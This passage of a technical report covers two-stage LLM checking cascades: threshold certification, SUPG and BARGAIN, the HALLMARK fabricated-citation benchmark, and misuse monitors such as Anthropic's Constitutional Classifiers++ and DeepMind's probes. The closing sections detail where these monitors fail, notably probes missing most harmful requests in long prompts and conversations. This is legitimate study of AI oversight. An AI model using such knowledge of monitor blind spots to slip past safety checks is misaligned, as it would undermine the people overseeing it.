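The source of the confidence score matters too. Jev's score is the probability it assigns to its verdict, which is more reliable than asking a language model to state its confidence in words or numbers. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* had a model judge dice with known odds. Its stated confidence was near certainty when it had no information and almost zero when it was told only that the dice were weighted. Bouchard left stated confidence out of his comparison of cascades because obtaining it takes an extra model call.

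Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained a small network to predict, from the cheap model's output, where the expensive model would do better. Escalating items based on these predictions worked better than using the cheap model's confidence in all three difficult situations. However, the network can overfit when the expensive model's mistakes are hard to predict, as happened when the dog specialist had been trained on somewhat more non-dog pictures. Learning an escalation rule is therefore most worthwhile when the adjudicator has clear, stable weaknesses.

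### Predicting the benefit of a call

Pona and colleagues applied this idea to probes in Calibrate-Then-Delegate, the system for detecting high-stakes conversations described earlier. It predicts the delegation value, which is the adjudicator's probability for the correct label minus the detector's. One of Jitkrittum and colleagues' networks predicted the same quantity from the cheap model's output probabilities. Pona and colleagues instead trained a second probe to predict it from internal activations, which contain more information than the detector's score alone. Training requires labelled examples that both the detector and the adjudicator have scored, and they used 1,380. The system calls the adjudicator only if the predicted value exceeds a threshold, and the adjudicator's score then replaces the detector's. The system can decide whether to escalate each conversation as it arrives,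 whereas McKenzie and colleagues' method ranks a whole batch first.

Two conversations show the difference. Both come from a test that used batches of 128 and allowed calls on 20 percent of items.

- **An unnecessary call.** In the wrist-scan case described earlier, the adjudicator wrongly overruled the detector, for a delegation value of −0.95. The conversation ranked 24th in uncertainty, so the median method escalated it. The second probe predicted a value of −0.66 and kept the detector's verdict.
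- **A missed call.** A user asked how to damage someone's car. The detector confidently rated this as low-stakes, while the adjudicator correctly rated it as high-stakes, for a delegation value of 1.00. The conversation ranked only 100th in uncertainty, so the median method left it alone. The second probe escalated it.

The second example matters more for a claim checker, because a screening cascade can't recover a confident miss. A second probe could recover some of these misses if the activations show where the detector tends to fail.

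Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets. Both probes used activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the adjudicator was Gemma-3-27B. With a budget of 35 percent, Calibrate-Then-Delegate improved AUC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over the median method. Most of the gain came from choosing better items to escalate. When both methods escalated exactly the same number of items, selecting by predicted value still improved AUC by 3.8 points and accuracy by 2.8 points.

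The difference in accuracy was larger with a bad adjudicator. Pona and colleagues replaced Gemma with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which was less accurate than the detector and had a negative average delegation value on all four datasets. At the same 35 percent budget, their method was 4.4 AUC points and 6.6 accuracy points ahead. It also stopped calling the adjudicator after about 35 percent of items, even with a budget of 80 percent, because further calls made the results worse.

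The second probe's predictions correlated only roughly with the true delegation value, with rank correlations of 0.33 for the strong adjudicator and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Half the examples in the test sets were high-stakes, and the size of the gain could be quite different for claims that are mostly true. An operator would have to retrain the second probe whenever the detector or adjudicator changed.

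Escalating the claims that the detector scores as most suspicious is a sensible starting point. The operator can then compare the detector and the adjudicator on labelled claims of different kinds, such as dates, citations and medical advice. If the adjudicator is consistently poor on one kind, a simple rule can keep those claims away from it or send them to a person. A second probe is worth building if it beats that rule on claims not used for training.

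### Turning a target into a threshold

Even a good signal needs a threshold, and guessing one from a few examples is risky. The operator can set it in five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as "escalate at most 30 percent of claims" or "catch at least 80 percent of false claims," and an acceptable chance of missing it.
2. Set aside a random sample of recent claims that played no part in training the detector.
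3. List the candidate thresholds and fix the order in which to test them, without looking at the sample.
4. Test them in that order and stop at the first failure.
5. From the thresholds that passed, pick the one that does best on the other measure, such as recall if the target was a budget.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides the statistical basis for this procedure. The method starts from the hypothesis that a given threshold misses the target, and certifies the threshold only if the data make that hypothesis implausible.

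Suppose the budget is 30 percent and a threshold escalates 125 of 500 sampled claims. That is 25 percent, but the sample might happen to contain unusually few suspicious claims. If the true escalation rate were exactly 30 percent, the expected number would be 150, and the probability of seeing 125 or fewer would be

P(Binomial(500, 0.30) ≤ 125) ≈ 0.008

This is the p-value. It would be smaller still if the true rate were above 30 percent. An operator who accepts a 10 percent chance of exceeding the budget can certify the threshold, because 0.008 is below 0.10. Here is a full sequence of tests:

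| Threshold | Escalated out of 500 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 110 (22.0%) | below 0.001 | Certified |
| 0.70 | 125 (25.0%) | 0.008 | Certified |
| 0.60 | 134 (26.8%) | 0.064 | Certified |
| 0.50 | 145 (29.0%) | 0.33 | Not certified; stop |

The operator should set the threshold at 0.60, which catches at least as many false claims as the stricter thresholds. A threshold of 0.50 fails even though its observed escalation rate is within the budget, because a true rate above 30 percent could easily produce 145 escalations.

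Fixing the order matters because each extra test is another chance to certify a bad threshold by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 10 percent among all the candidates. With 100 candidates, each p-value would have to be 0.001 or less, and the threshold with 125 escalations would fail. A fixed order avoids this stricter cutoff because testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes by luck, which has at most a 10 percent chance of happening.

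Pona and colleagues measured how much a statistical test helps when choosing the threshold. They required an accuracy of at least 80 percent, accepted a 10 percent chance of missing it, and repeated the calibration on 500 random splits of their data. Choosing a threshold that looked accurate enough on the calibration data missed the target in 43.6 percent of trials, compared with 5.6 percent when the threshold also had to pass the test. But the tested thresholds escalated 45 percent of items on average, while the untested ones escalated 21 percent, and in a third of trials no threshold passed. When none passes, the operator needs more labelled data, a better cascade or a lower target.

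#### Why recall is harder to certify

The operator can test a budget just by counting escalations, without knowing which claims are false, so the sample can be large. With 10,000 claims, an observed escalation rate of up to about 29.4 percent would pass the test, compared with 27.2 percent for 500 claims.

Recall has to be tested on claims that a reliable reference has identified as false, and the thresholds are tested in the opposite order, from lowest to highest. If 5 percent of claims are false, a random sample of 500 contains only about 25 false ones. Certifying a recall of 80 percent with the same 10 percent risk requires the detector to catch 23 of the 25, or 92 percent. A detector with a true recall of 90 percent would do this only about half the time. With 200 false claims, catching 168 (84 percent) is enough, but finding 200 false claims requires checking about 4,000 random ones.

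A higher target may be impossible to certify. Even catching all 25 false claims wouldn't establish a recall of 95 percent, because a detector with exactly that recall would catch all of them 28 percent of the time. The operator would need a sample with at least 45 false claims, and the detector would have to catch every one.

One sample can serve both a budget and a recall target, but there may be no threshold that meets both. If the recall target requires a threshold of 0.40 or lower and the budget requires 0.60 or higher, more testing won't help. The operator has to improve the detector, raise the budget or accept more missed errors.

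### Getting more from each label

*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) presents SUPG, a method for cases where positive examples are scarce. Biologists wanted to find hummingbirds in about nine months of video, where fewer than one frame in a thousand showed a bird. A cheap image model could score every frame, but people could label only a few thousand, and a random sample of that size would have included hardly any birds.

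SUPG samples items for labeling in proportion to the square root of their score, so a claim scoring 0.64 would be four times as likely to be labeled as one scoring 0.04. Sampling in direct proportion to the score would make it 16 times as likely and rely too heavily on the detector. SUPG also samples some items regardless of score, in case the detector is badly wrong. It then gives each sampled low-scoring item more weight to correct for the uneven sampling, and uses confidence intervals to choose a threshold that should meet the recall or precision target.

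Earlier systems typically chose a cutoff that met the target on a validation set. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that these systems ran 10 to 3,000 times faster than exhaustive checking but guaranteed neither recall nor precision. When Kang and colleagues tested this approach with a target of 90 percent recall, it missed the target in up to half of the runs, and on one dataset recall fell as low as 20 percent.

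Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, argue that SUPG still wastes labels and that its guarantee holds only for very large samples. Their method, BARGAIN, has versions for precision, recall and accuracy. The accuracy version decides when a small model's answer can stand in for a large model's:

1. It starts with the items on which the small model is most confident.
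2. It draws random items from that group, gets the large model's answers and tests whether the two models agree often enough.
3. If they do, it lowers the confidence threshold and tests the larger group.
4. It stops when a group seems unlikely to pass without many more labels, and uses the last threshold that passed.

BARGAIN uses few labels on low-confidence items, which the system will send to the large model anyway. It can also check the result of its statistical test after every new label without making the test invalid, so it can stop labeling as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

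Zeighami and colleagues tested BARGAIN on four text-classification tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the small model and GPT-4o as the large one. The target was 90 percent agreement. Since SUPG has no version for accuracy targets, they adapted it for the comparison. The table shows the share of large-model calls that each method avoided.

| Task | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one threshold per answer |
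|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3% | 42% | 37% |
| Court opinions | 24% | 48% | 59% |
| Film scripts | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4% | 48% | 43% |

Separate thresholds helped with court opinions and film scripts, perhaps because the small model's confidence was more reliable for one answer than for the other. The same could be true in a claim checker, where accepting a "true" verdict carries different risks from accepting a "false" one. The film scripts also show that a guarantee doesn't ensure savings, because the method correctly sends nearly everything to the large model when the small model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two models will agree.

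### Where the guarantees stop

These methods assume that future claims resemble the calibration sample. Kang and colleagues set thresholds for 95 percent recall on one dataset, then applied them to a changed version. Recall fell to 54 percent on pictures with added fog and to 89 percent on video of the same street from a different day. SUPG met the target in both cases, but only because it used new labels from the changed data. An operator should recalibrate after changing the language model, the prompt or the detector, and at regular intervals in between, because users change what they ask about.

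*When to Trust the Cheap Check* offers an algorithm for data that arrive one item at a time. The algorithm limits wrong acceptances and rejections even if the mix of incoming items changes. In experiments on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, it was about as reliable as running the expensive check on every item. But mathematical answers are easier to verify than most factual claims, so the result may not carry over to an adjudicator that searches the web.

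Learn-then-Test also assumes the sampled items are independent, but claims from one answer often aren't. If a model confuses two people with the same name, ten claims in a biography may be wrong for the same reason. At 23 claims per answer, 500 claims could come from 22 answers and carry much less information than the binomial test assumes. The simplest solution is to take one random claim from each of 500 answers.

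#### Errors in the low scores

Zeighami and colleagues proved that if a method samples high-scoring items more often and guarantees a recall target on every possible dataset, it must have low precision when there are few positives (here, false claims). Those few false claims could be anywhere among the low scores, so the only way to be sure of catching them is to escalate almost everything.

In a test of this danger, 100 similarly scored pictures from a set of 50,000 were relabelled as positives. When those pictures lay at certain points in the ranking, SUPG missed its recall target in more than 75 percent of runs, although the permitted rate was 10 percent. False claims that the detector confidently passes could have the same effect.

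BARGAIN's recall version gets around the limit by letting the user weaken the guarantee. It can ignore score ranges where positives are very rare, by default below 2 percent of items. This worked well on Zeighami and colleagues' datasets, where most positives had high scores, but it could be seriously misleading for a claim checker. In the million-claim example, the detector passes 765,000 claims, of which 5,000 (0.65 percent) are false. A method that ignored those low scores would leave a tenth of all the errors out of its recall figure, and only an audit sample would reveal them.

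#### Agreement with the adjudicator

BARGAIN treats the large model's answer as correct by definition. hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, a practical guide to the method, stresses that its accuracy target measures agreement with the large model, not with human labels. This target suits an operator who already trusts the large model and wants the same answers for less money, but it doesn't measure how many false claims the system catches.

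If the adjudicator is right about 90 percent of claims and the cascade agrees with it on 90 percent, the cascade's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent, depending on which of the two is right when they disagree.

Recall can be further off. In the million-claim example, an adjudicator that checked everything would mark 90,000 claims as false, though 47,500 of them are true. If the operator sets the detector's threshold to catch 90 percent of the claims the adjudicator would mark, the detector may miss 9,000 of them, and in the worst case all 9,000 are actually false. The adjudicator also misses 7,500 false claims, which the recall calculation leaves out. A cascade with a certified recall of 90 percent could therefore catch only 33,500 of the 50,000 false claims, or 67 percent.

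To certify true recall, the operator needs calibration labels from people or from another reference that doesn't share the adjudicator's errors. These labels are expensive, but the operator needs them only for the sample and can also use them to measure the adjudicator's recall and false-positive rate.

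## Does the design work on fabricated citations?

Citations are a convenient test for a cascade because it is usually easy to establish whether a paper with the stated title and authors exists. Fabricated citations are also a practical problem. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues checked 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed at least 100 fabricated citations (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). According to Fortune (2026), these appeared in at least 53 papers, each of which had been assigned three or more reviewers.

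Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found more in *Phantom References*. About one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two references that were probably fabricated, even without counting small errors such as a wrong year. Their checker is itself a cascade that looks up references in bibliographic databases and searches the web only for those it can't resolve. One large scan cost about 4 cents per paper.

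Scans like these can't measure recall, but *HALLMARK* can, because it uses references with known answers.

### The benchmark and the cascade

*HALLMARK* contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a standard format for storing citation details. Of these, 1,036 are correct and 1,490 contain one of 14 types of error. Three tiers describe how much work a person would need to find the error:

- **Easy:** a single check is enough. The authors may be "John Doe and Jane Smith", or the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) may lead nowhere.
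- **Medium:** the checker has to compare several details, for example when a real title appears with another paper's authors.
- **Hard:** the title differs from a real one by a word or two, as in "Attention Is All You Want", or the whole paper is a plausible invention.

The benchmark tests only the details of the reference, so a real paper cited for something it doesn't say, as in the earlier SimpleQA example, would pass.

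The cascade's first stage is bibtex-updater, a rule-based program by the same developers. It searches several databases, picks the record that best matches the title and authors, and compares that record with the reference field by field. It then marks the reference as false, valid or undecided. It defers only the undecided references to a language model, which can make up to five tool calls for each.

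On the 1,119 development references, 606 of them false, the first stage marked 384 as false and 498 as valid. It forwarded the other 237, or 21 percent, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. Sonnet marked 151 as false and 2 as valid, and left 84 undecided. With undecided references counted as false, the cascade flagged 619, including 600 of the 606 false references and 19 of the 513 correct ones.

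The developers also tried simpler arrangements of the same parts. The last column of this table applies the earlier precision formula to the development results, assuming 2 percent of references are false.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | False-positive rate, held-out references | Precision if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 8.0% | 25% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.6% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 10% |
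| Sonnet 4.6, free to call bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 34.3% | 4% |
| **Cascade with Sonnet 4.6** | 99.0% | 3.7% | 5.8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% | 48.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, free to call bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% | 35.6% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, always given bibtex-updater's output | 84.3% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 11% |
| **Cascade with GPT-5.1** | 97.4% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 34% |

With Sonnet, the cascade and the free agent have the same recall, but the agent raises more than eleven times as many false alarms. The two runs took place in different months, and Sonnet's behaviour changed between them, but far too little to explain the gap. On the 831 held-out references, the Sonnet cascade again reached 99.0 percent recall, but its false-positive rate rose to 5.8 percent, which would lower precision to about 26 percent.

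The cascade is probably cheaper too. The developers estimate that the free Sonnet agent costs $13.25 per 1,000 references. If checking a forwarded reference costs the same as checking an average one, the cascade would cost about $2.80 per 1,000, since bibtex-updater costs almost nothing to run.

### Why the agents raise so many false alarms

An agent with access to several databases tends to flag a reference as soon as one of them has no matching record. But no database is complete, and a real paper is often missing from at least one.

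To isolate this effect, the developers removed the language model and applied fixed rules to searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. A database counted as having the paper if it returned a title at least 85 percent similar to the cited one.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the paper | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
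| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Every row uses the same evidence, so the fifteenfold difference in false alarms comes only from the rule. The strictest rule has low recall because it misses any reference that gives a real title with the wrong authors or venue. bibtex-updater catches most of these by also checking whether the reference contradicts the record it finds.

A failed search can also look like a missing paper. In one run, 53.7 percent of references had at least one database lookup that never finished. Adding access keys and slowing the requests cut this to 10.0 percent. A checker that doesn't distinguish a failed lookup from an empty result will flag real papers whenever a database is overloaded.

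Missing records explain the comparison in the main table less directly, because the free agents there called bibtex-updater, which already combines several databases. Their instructions described results such as "not found" or "title mismatch" as signs of fabrication, so the agents may likewise have given ambiguous results too much weight. Access to the tool more than tripled Sonnet's false-positive rate, which was 12.7 percent without it in the same month's test. GPT-5.1 already flagged 41 percent of correct references without any tool, so lookups can't explain most of its false alarms.

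Giving GPT-5.1 the output of bibtex-updater every time reduced false alarms, but GPT-5.1 rejected many of the errors the tool had correctly found. When a citation listed the wrong authors for a real paper, bibtex-updater caught 98.5 percent of the errors and GPT-5.1 alone caught 44.8 percent. Together they caught only 47.8 percent, because GPT-5.1 often dismissed the mismatches as database mistakes. In the cascade, the language model can't overrule the first stage's firm verdicts.

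Routing also keeps most correct references from reaching the model. The counts above imply that the first stage accepted at least 492 of the 513 correct references, so Sonnet could have wrongly flagged at most 21. When Sonnet ran as a free agent, it received all 513 and wrongly flagged about 221.

#### How much did the language model add?

Sonnet hardly affected the cascade's result, because it cleared only 2 of the 237 references it received, and those it left undecided counted as false anyway. Flagging everything the first stage forwarded, without calling a language model, would have given a recall of at least 99.0 percent and a false-positive rate of at most 4.1 percent. GPT-5.1 cleared 11 references, and at least 10 of those were false.

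So on this set the benefit came from the first stage and the decision to treat its undecided cases as false, but these don't fully explain the result. When the developers scored bibtex-updater alone, with undecided cases treated as false, its false-positive rate was 14.0 percent. It accepted 442 references in that run, compared with 498 as the first stage of the cascade. Sonnet cleared only two references, so it can't be the reason for the difference. The databases may have responded differently, or the cascade may sort the tool's results by another rule.

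A test on biomedical papers gives better evidence for the second stage. bibtex-updater was built around machine-learning papers, and it couldn't decide on 71 percent of 152 correct biomedical references, or about 108. With Sonnet as the second stage, the cascade gave a verdict on all 152 and wrongly flagged about 29, a false-positive rate of 18.9 percent, with recall of 97.5 percent. Sonnet must therefore have correctly cleared at least 79 of the undecided references. A language model seems most useful when the first stage leaves many correct references undecided, but it can also wrongly flag the most references in that case.

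### What a flag means for reviewers and authors

The developers give the example of a conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each, or half a million references. If 2 percent were false, the Sonnet cascade would produce about 28,000 flags, of which 9,900 would be right. The free agent would produce about 221,000 flags to find the same 9,900 errors. At one minute per flag, checking them would take about 470 hours for the cascade and 3,700 for the agent.

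The 2 percent figure may be too high. Russinovich and colleagues, who used a narrower definition, found rates usually below 1 percent of references. At 1 percent, the cascade's precision falls to 21 percent. *HALLMARK* reports a rate indistinguishable from zero in the real submissions its developers examined, and at such a rate nearly every flag would be wrong.

Even a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent is high for an individual author. A paper with 50 correct references would get about two false flags on average. If the errors were independent, it would have an 85 percent chance of getting at least one. In practice the errors probably cluster, so more papers would get no false flags and others would get several.

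Some authors face a higher risk of false alarms than others. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false-positive rate was 44 percent for references to papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and 9 percent for those from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. None of the correct ICML references had a DOI, while all the CVPR ones did. The rate for bibtex-updater, which raises few false alarms, varied by only 6 percentage points across the five conferences tested.

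A confirmed flag can have serious consequences. ACL, a language-processing conference, rejected papers with hallucinated references after they had passed peer review, and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans.

ICLR (2026), another machine-learning conference, put people between the automated check and the penalty:

1. A program extracted the references from each submission and checked them against several databases and a web search.
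2. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews, examined the flagged references.
3. The program chairs then checked all the flagged references themselves, so at least three people reviewed each affected paper.
4. The conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references, and authors could appeal.

ICLR describes the program's false-positive rate as significant but gives no figure. One cause was that authors had translated foreign-language titles into English, and searches for the English titles found nothing. A person can recognise this quickly, which is a good reason to show reviewers what the program searched for and what it found. *HALLMARK* recommends giving authors the same evidence, so they can clear a false flag by supplying a working identifier.

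### Recent papers and changing models

A language model may label a real paper as fabricated because the paper appeared after the model's training data ended. The developers measured this by testing twelve models, without tools, on 300 correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose to 75.9 percent, from 41.1 percent on older papers. Eight of the twelve models had rates of about 60 percent or more. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 12.0 and 7.3 percent, perhaps because they were better calibrated or some of the papers were in their training data.

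Reminding GPT-5.1 of its knowledge cutoff removed the false alarms, but only because the model left 94 percent of recent references undecided. It also left 53 percent of older ones undecided. Sonnet was more selective, leaving 49 percent of recent references and 9 percent of older ones undecided.

Databases don't fully solve the problem, since they can take weeks or months to add new papers. On 35 real preprints from February 2026, 15 of 18 checkers wrongly flagged all of them. The developers didn't run the cascade on the 2024–2025 set, so its low false-positive rate applies mainly to papers from 2021 to 2023. Authors who cite the newest work are likely to see more false flags.

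Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. The developers tested Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and again in September, with the same prompt, references and settings.

| Model, without tools | Recall, May → September | False-positive rate, May → September | Precision if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% → 91.6% | 12.7% → 16.1% | 11% → 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | 75.2% → 90.6% | 7.2% → 15.4% | 18% → 11% |

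Both models caught more errors in September than in May, but Opus's false-positive rate more than doubled. A conference that had planned its reviewers' workload from the May results would have had far too few reviewers. The developers used the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, so the change could have come from the models or from how the service ran them.

An operator should therefore rerun a fixed set of labelled examples regularly, even when the model's name and the prompt stay the same. A change in the second stage could do only limited damage on the development references, because few correct ones reached that stage, but it could do much more on the biomedical references, where most of the correct ones did.

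### How far do the results carry over?

The developers built bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, whose error types partly mirror the tool's checks. They therefore treat the tool's results, and those of the cascades that use it, as an upper bound. Nobody has yet tested the cascade with an independent first stage.

The choice of correct references may favor the tool even more than the choice of errors does. The developers included a reference as correct only if they could find its title in at least two databases, so a database search could confirm all of them. Real bibliographies also contain old books, reports and obscure papers that a search can't confirm, and the false-positive rate could be considerably higher on those.

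There is some evidence that bibtex-updater doesn't merely reproduce the benchmark's labels. An audit found 52 real papers that the developers had wrongly labelled as hallucinated, and the tool had accepted 40 of them. The majority verdict of three language models was right on only a third of the 52.

Most of the false references are also artificial. Only 108 come from real incidents, and most of the others are correct references that the developers altered. Artificial errors aren't always easier to find than real ones. Altered references usually contain one wrong detail, whereas 79 percent of the real cases examined contain several. bibtex-updater caught every development reference with several wrong details but only 75 percent of those with one. But GPT-5.1 caught 85 percent of altered references and only 66 percent of those that a language model had written.

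A separate test used 341 journal citations that ChatGPT had produced and people had checked by hand. GPT-5.1, free to call bibtex-updater, had a recall of 97.5 percent and left 22 references undecided. Its false-positive rate was 4.5 percent, compared with 47.0 percent on the development references. The correct citations in the ChatGPT set were mostly well-indexed articles that the tool could confirm, so the agent had few ambiguous results to misread. The developers didn't test the cascade on this set, but it could hardly have reduced false alarms by much. Its advantage over an agent that can call the tool freely seems to depend on how many correct references have incomplete or conflicting records.

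The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. Four of the 14 error types involve real papers cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference or an incomplete author list. They make up about 27 percent of the false references in the held-out set. The developers rescored the systems in three ways, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines false alarms and missed false references into a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

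| How the four types count | Sonnet cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| As hallucinations | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Left out of the test | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| As acceptable references | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The cascade flags nearly all of these inaccurate references, which helps an author who is correcting a bibliography but may lead a conference to accuse people of inventing papers that exist. Conferences disagree about what counts as a fabricated citation. ICML's 2026 instructions exclude a wrong venue or a few missing authors, while ICLR counted "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" along with papers that don't exist. An operator has to define fabrication before choosing between the cascade and the detector alone, because the detector alone does slightly better under the narrowest definition.

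## What has monitoring at large scale shown?

The most detailed figures on two-stage monitoring of live traffic come from systems that look for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons, rather than factual errors. The findings about costs apply fairly directly to claim checking, as does the advantage of escalating a suspicious item instead of blocking it. The detection rates are less useful because misuse is much rarer than factual error. A misuse monitor can therefore pass nearly all of its traffic, but a claim checker has to escalate at least as many claims as the number of errors it is meant to catch.

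The two tasks also need different evidence. A classifier can usually detect instructions for making a weapon from the conversation alone. But the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" doesn't show whether the date is right, and the detector and adjudicator may both be unable to judge it without a search. Misuse examples are also easier to label. Anthropic generated its training data from written rules about what its models may and may not help with, while factual labels require research that can be wrong.

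### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. While Claude is writing, a linear probe scores the conversation, using activations from the model's layers.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the conversation to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The classifier reads the prompt and the response together.
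3. The system combines the two raw scores and refuses to continue if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In most of the cascades described so far, the second stage's verdict replaces the first's. Anthropic's system instead combines the probe's score with the classifier's, because the two make different errors. In tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than a second, smaller classifier's scores did, and the probe and classifier together detected more than either alone. A claim checker could combine scores in the same way, although a source that settles the question should outweigh any probe.

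Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is reasonable if nearly all traffic is harmless, but neither precision nor recall can be calculated from this figure.

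The table compares four versions of the system, with computing costs relative to the first.

| System | Computing cost | Production queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe uses about 40 times less compute than the single larger classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. It flags slightly more queries than the other cascade, but it did best of the four systems in adversarial testing.

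#### Where the savings came from

Part of the fortyfold saving came from a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline, which had already cut the larger classifier's compute to a third before the cascade was added. Running the newer classifier on all traffic would take about 50 units of compute on the table's scale, so the probe and selective escalation account for the remaining factor of about 14.

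The cascade without a probe saved much less because its first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second. With 10 percent of traffic escalated, the cascade cost roughly 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as the second stage alone. The first stage accounted for 77 percent of that cost, so escalating less traffic would have saved little more.

A first stage that uses a probe needs very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. With a probe, nearly all of the system's computation depends on the escalation rate and the computation each escalation requires.

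Anthropic estimates that using the system to monitor Claude Opus 4.0 would add about 1 percent to the computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the system's first version. The same monitor would add a larger percentage for a model that takes less computation to run.

A claim checker would also have to escalate more. If 5 percent of claims were false, and its detector caught 60 percent of those and wrongly escalated 5.5 percent of true claims, it would escalate 8.2 percent of all claims. Each escalated claim might need a web search as well as a model call.

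#### A detail that claim checkers should not copy

During training, Anthropic's probe averages its raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens:

average score at token t = (1/16) × (sum of the scores of token t and the 15 before it)

In live use, it keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number. Averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering a refusal, and it works because harmful instructions usually span many tokens.

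A factual error may be only one token long, so averaging scores over many tokens can hide it. Suppose the token with the wrong digits in a date has a raw score of 4, which corresponds to a 98 percent probability of error, and the 15 tokens before it each score −4. The average is −3.5, or about 3 percent, and the error would probably go undetected. Obeso and colleagues' probe avoids this by using the highest score within each name or date.

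### Comparing cheap first stages

Before building the 2026 system, Anthropic researchers compared several first-stage detectors that needed little compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors to recognise prompts seeking information about biological weapons. They paired each detector with the same second stage, a classifier as large as the model it protected.

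Two detectors did especially well. One, a linear probe with a moving average, added about 0.1 percent to the main model's computation, and its performance fell between those of two separate classifiers that added 2 and 9 percent. The other reused most of the main model and retrained only its last layer. It added about 4 percent and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added 25 percent. The computation figures for these two detectors are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

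With either detector in front, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone, with no significant loss in performance. The probe was the better detector when the whole cascade had to cost less than 5 percent as much as the large classifier.

Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors between the two stages. With a low enough threshold, the first stage removed many conversations that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few that it would have correctly flagged. The same mechanism raised precision in the million-claim example.

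The researchers' cost formula counts only the harmless prompts that reach the second stage, because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. A claim checker can't leave out false claims in the same way, because they made up 45,000 of the 235,000 escalations in the million-claim example, almost a fifth. The researchers also measured performance only at false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. A claim checker may operate at 20 percent, where a different detector could be best.

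### Long prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested deferral on requests for help with cyberattacks, using the two-threshold system described earlier. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The results informed the probes that Google uses with Gemini, but they come from test sets, not live traffic.

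They also report a setting in which the cascade deferred 8 percent of requests to Flash and had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone. Since the probe is nearly free, that setting should cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone, so the figure of one fiftieth presumably refers to a setting with fewer deferrals. The error bars overlap widely, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade matched Flash for much less money, not that it beat Flash.

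Flash gave better results as the second stage than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget, even though the researchers didn't count the price of Pro's reasoning tokens.

These results depend on how the researchers weighted errors. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed harmful request, because harmful requests are rare. A medical claim checker might use the opposite weights, which would change the thresholds and the best share of items to escalate.

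The probes performed worse on long prompts and conversations. The table shows the share of harmful requests each classifier missed and its false alarms on long harmless prompts. The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens.

| Classifier | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, conversations | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
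| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
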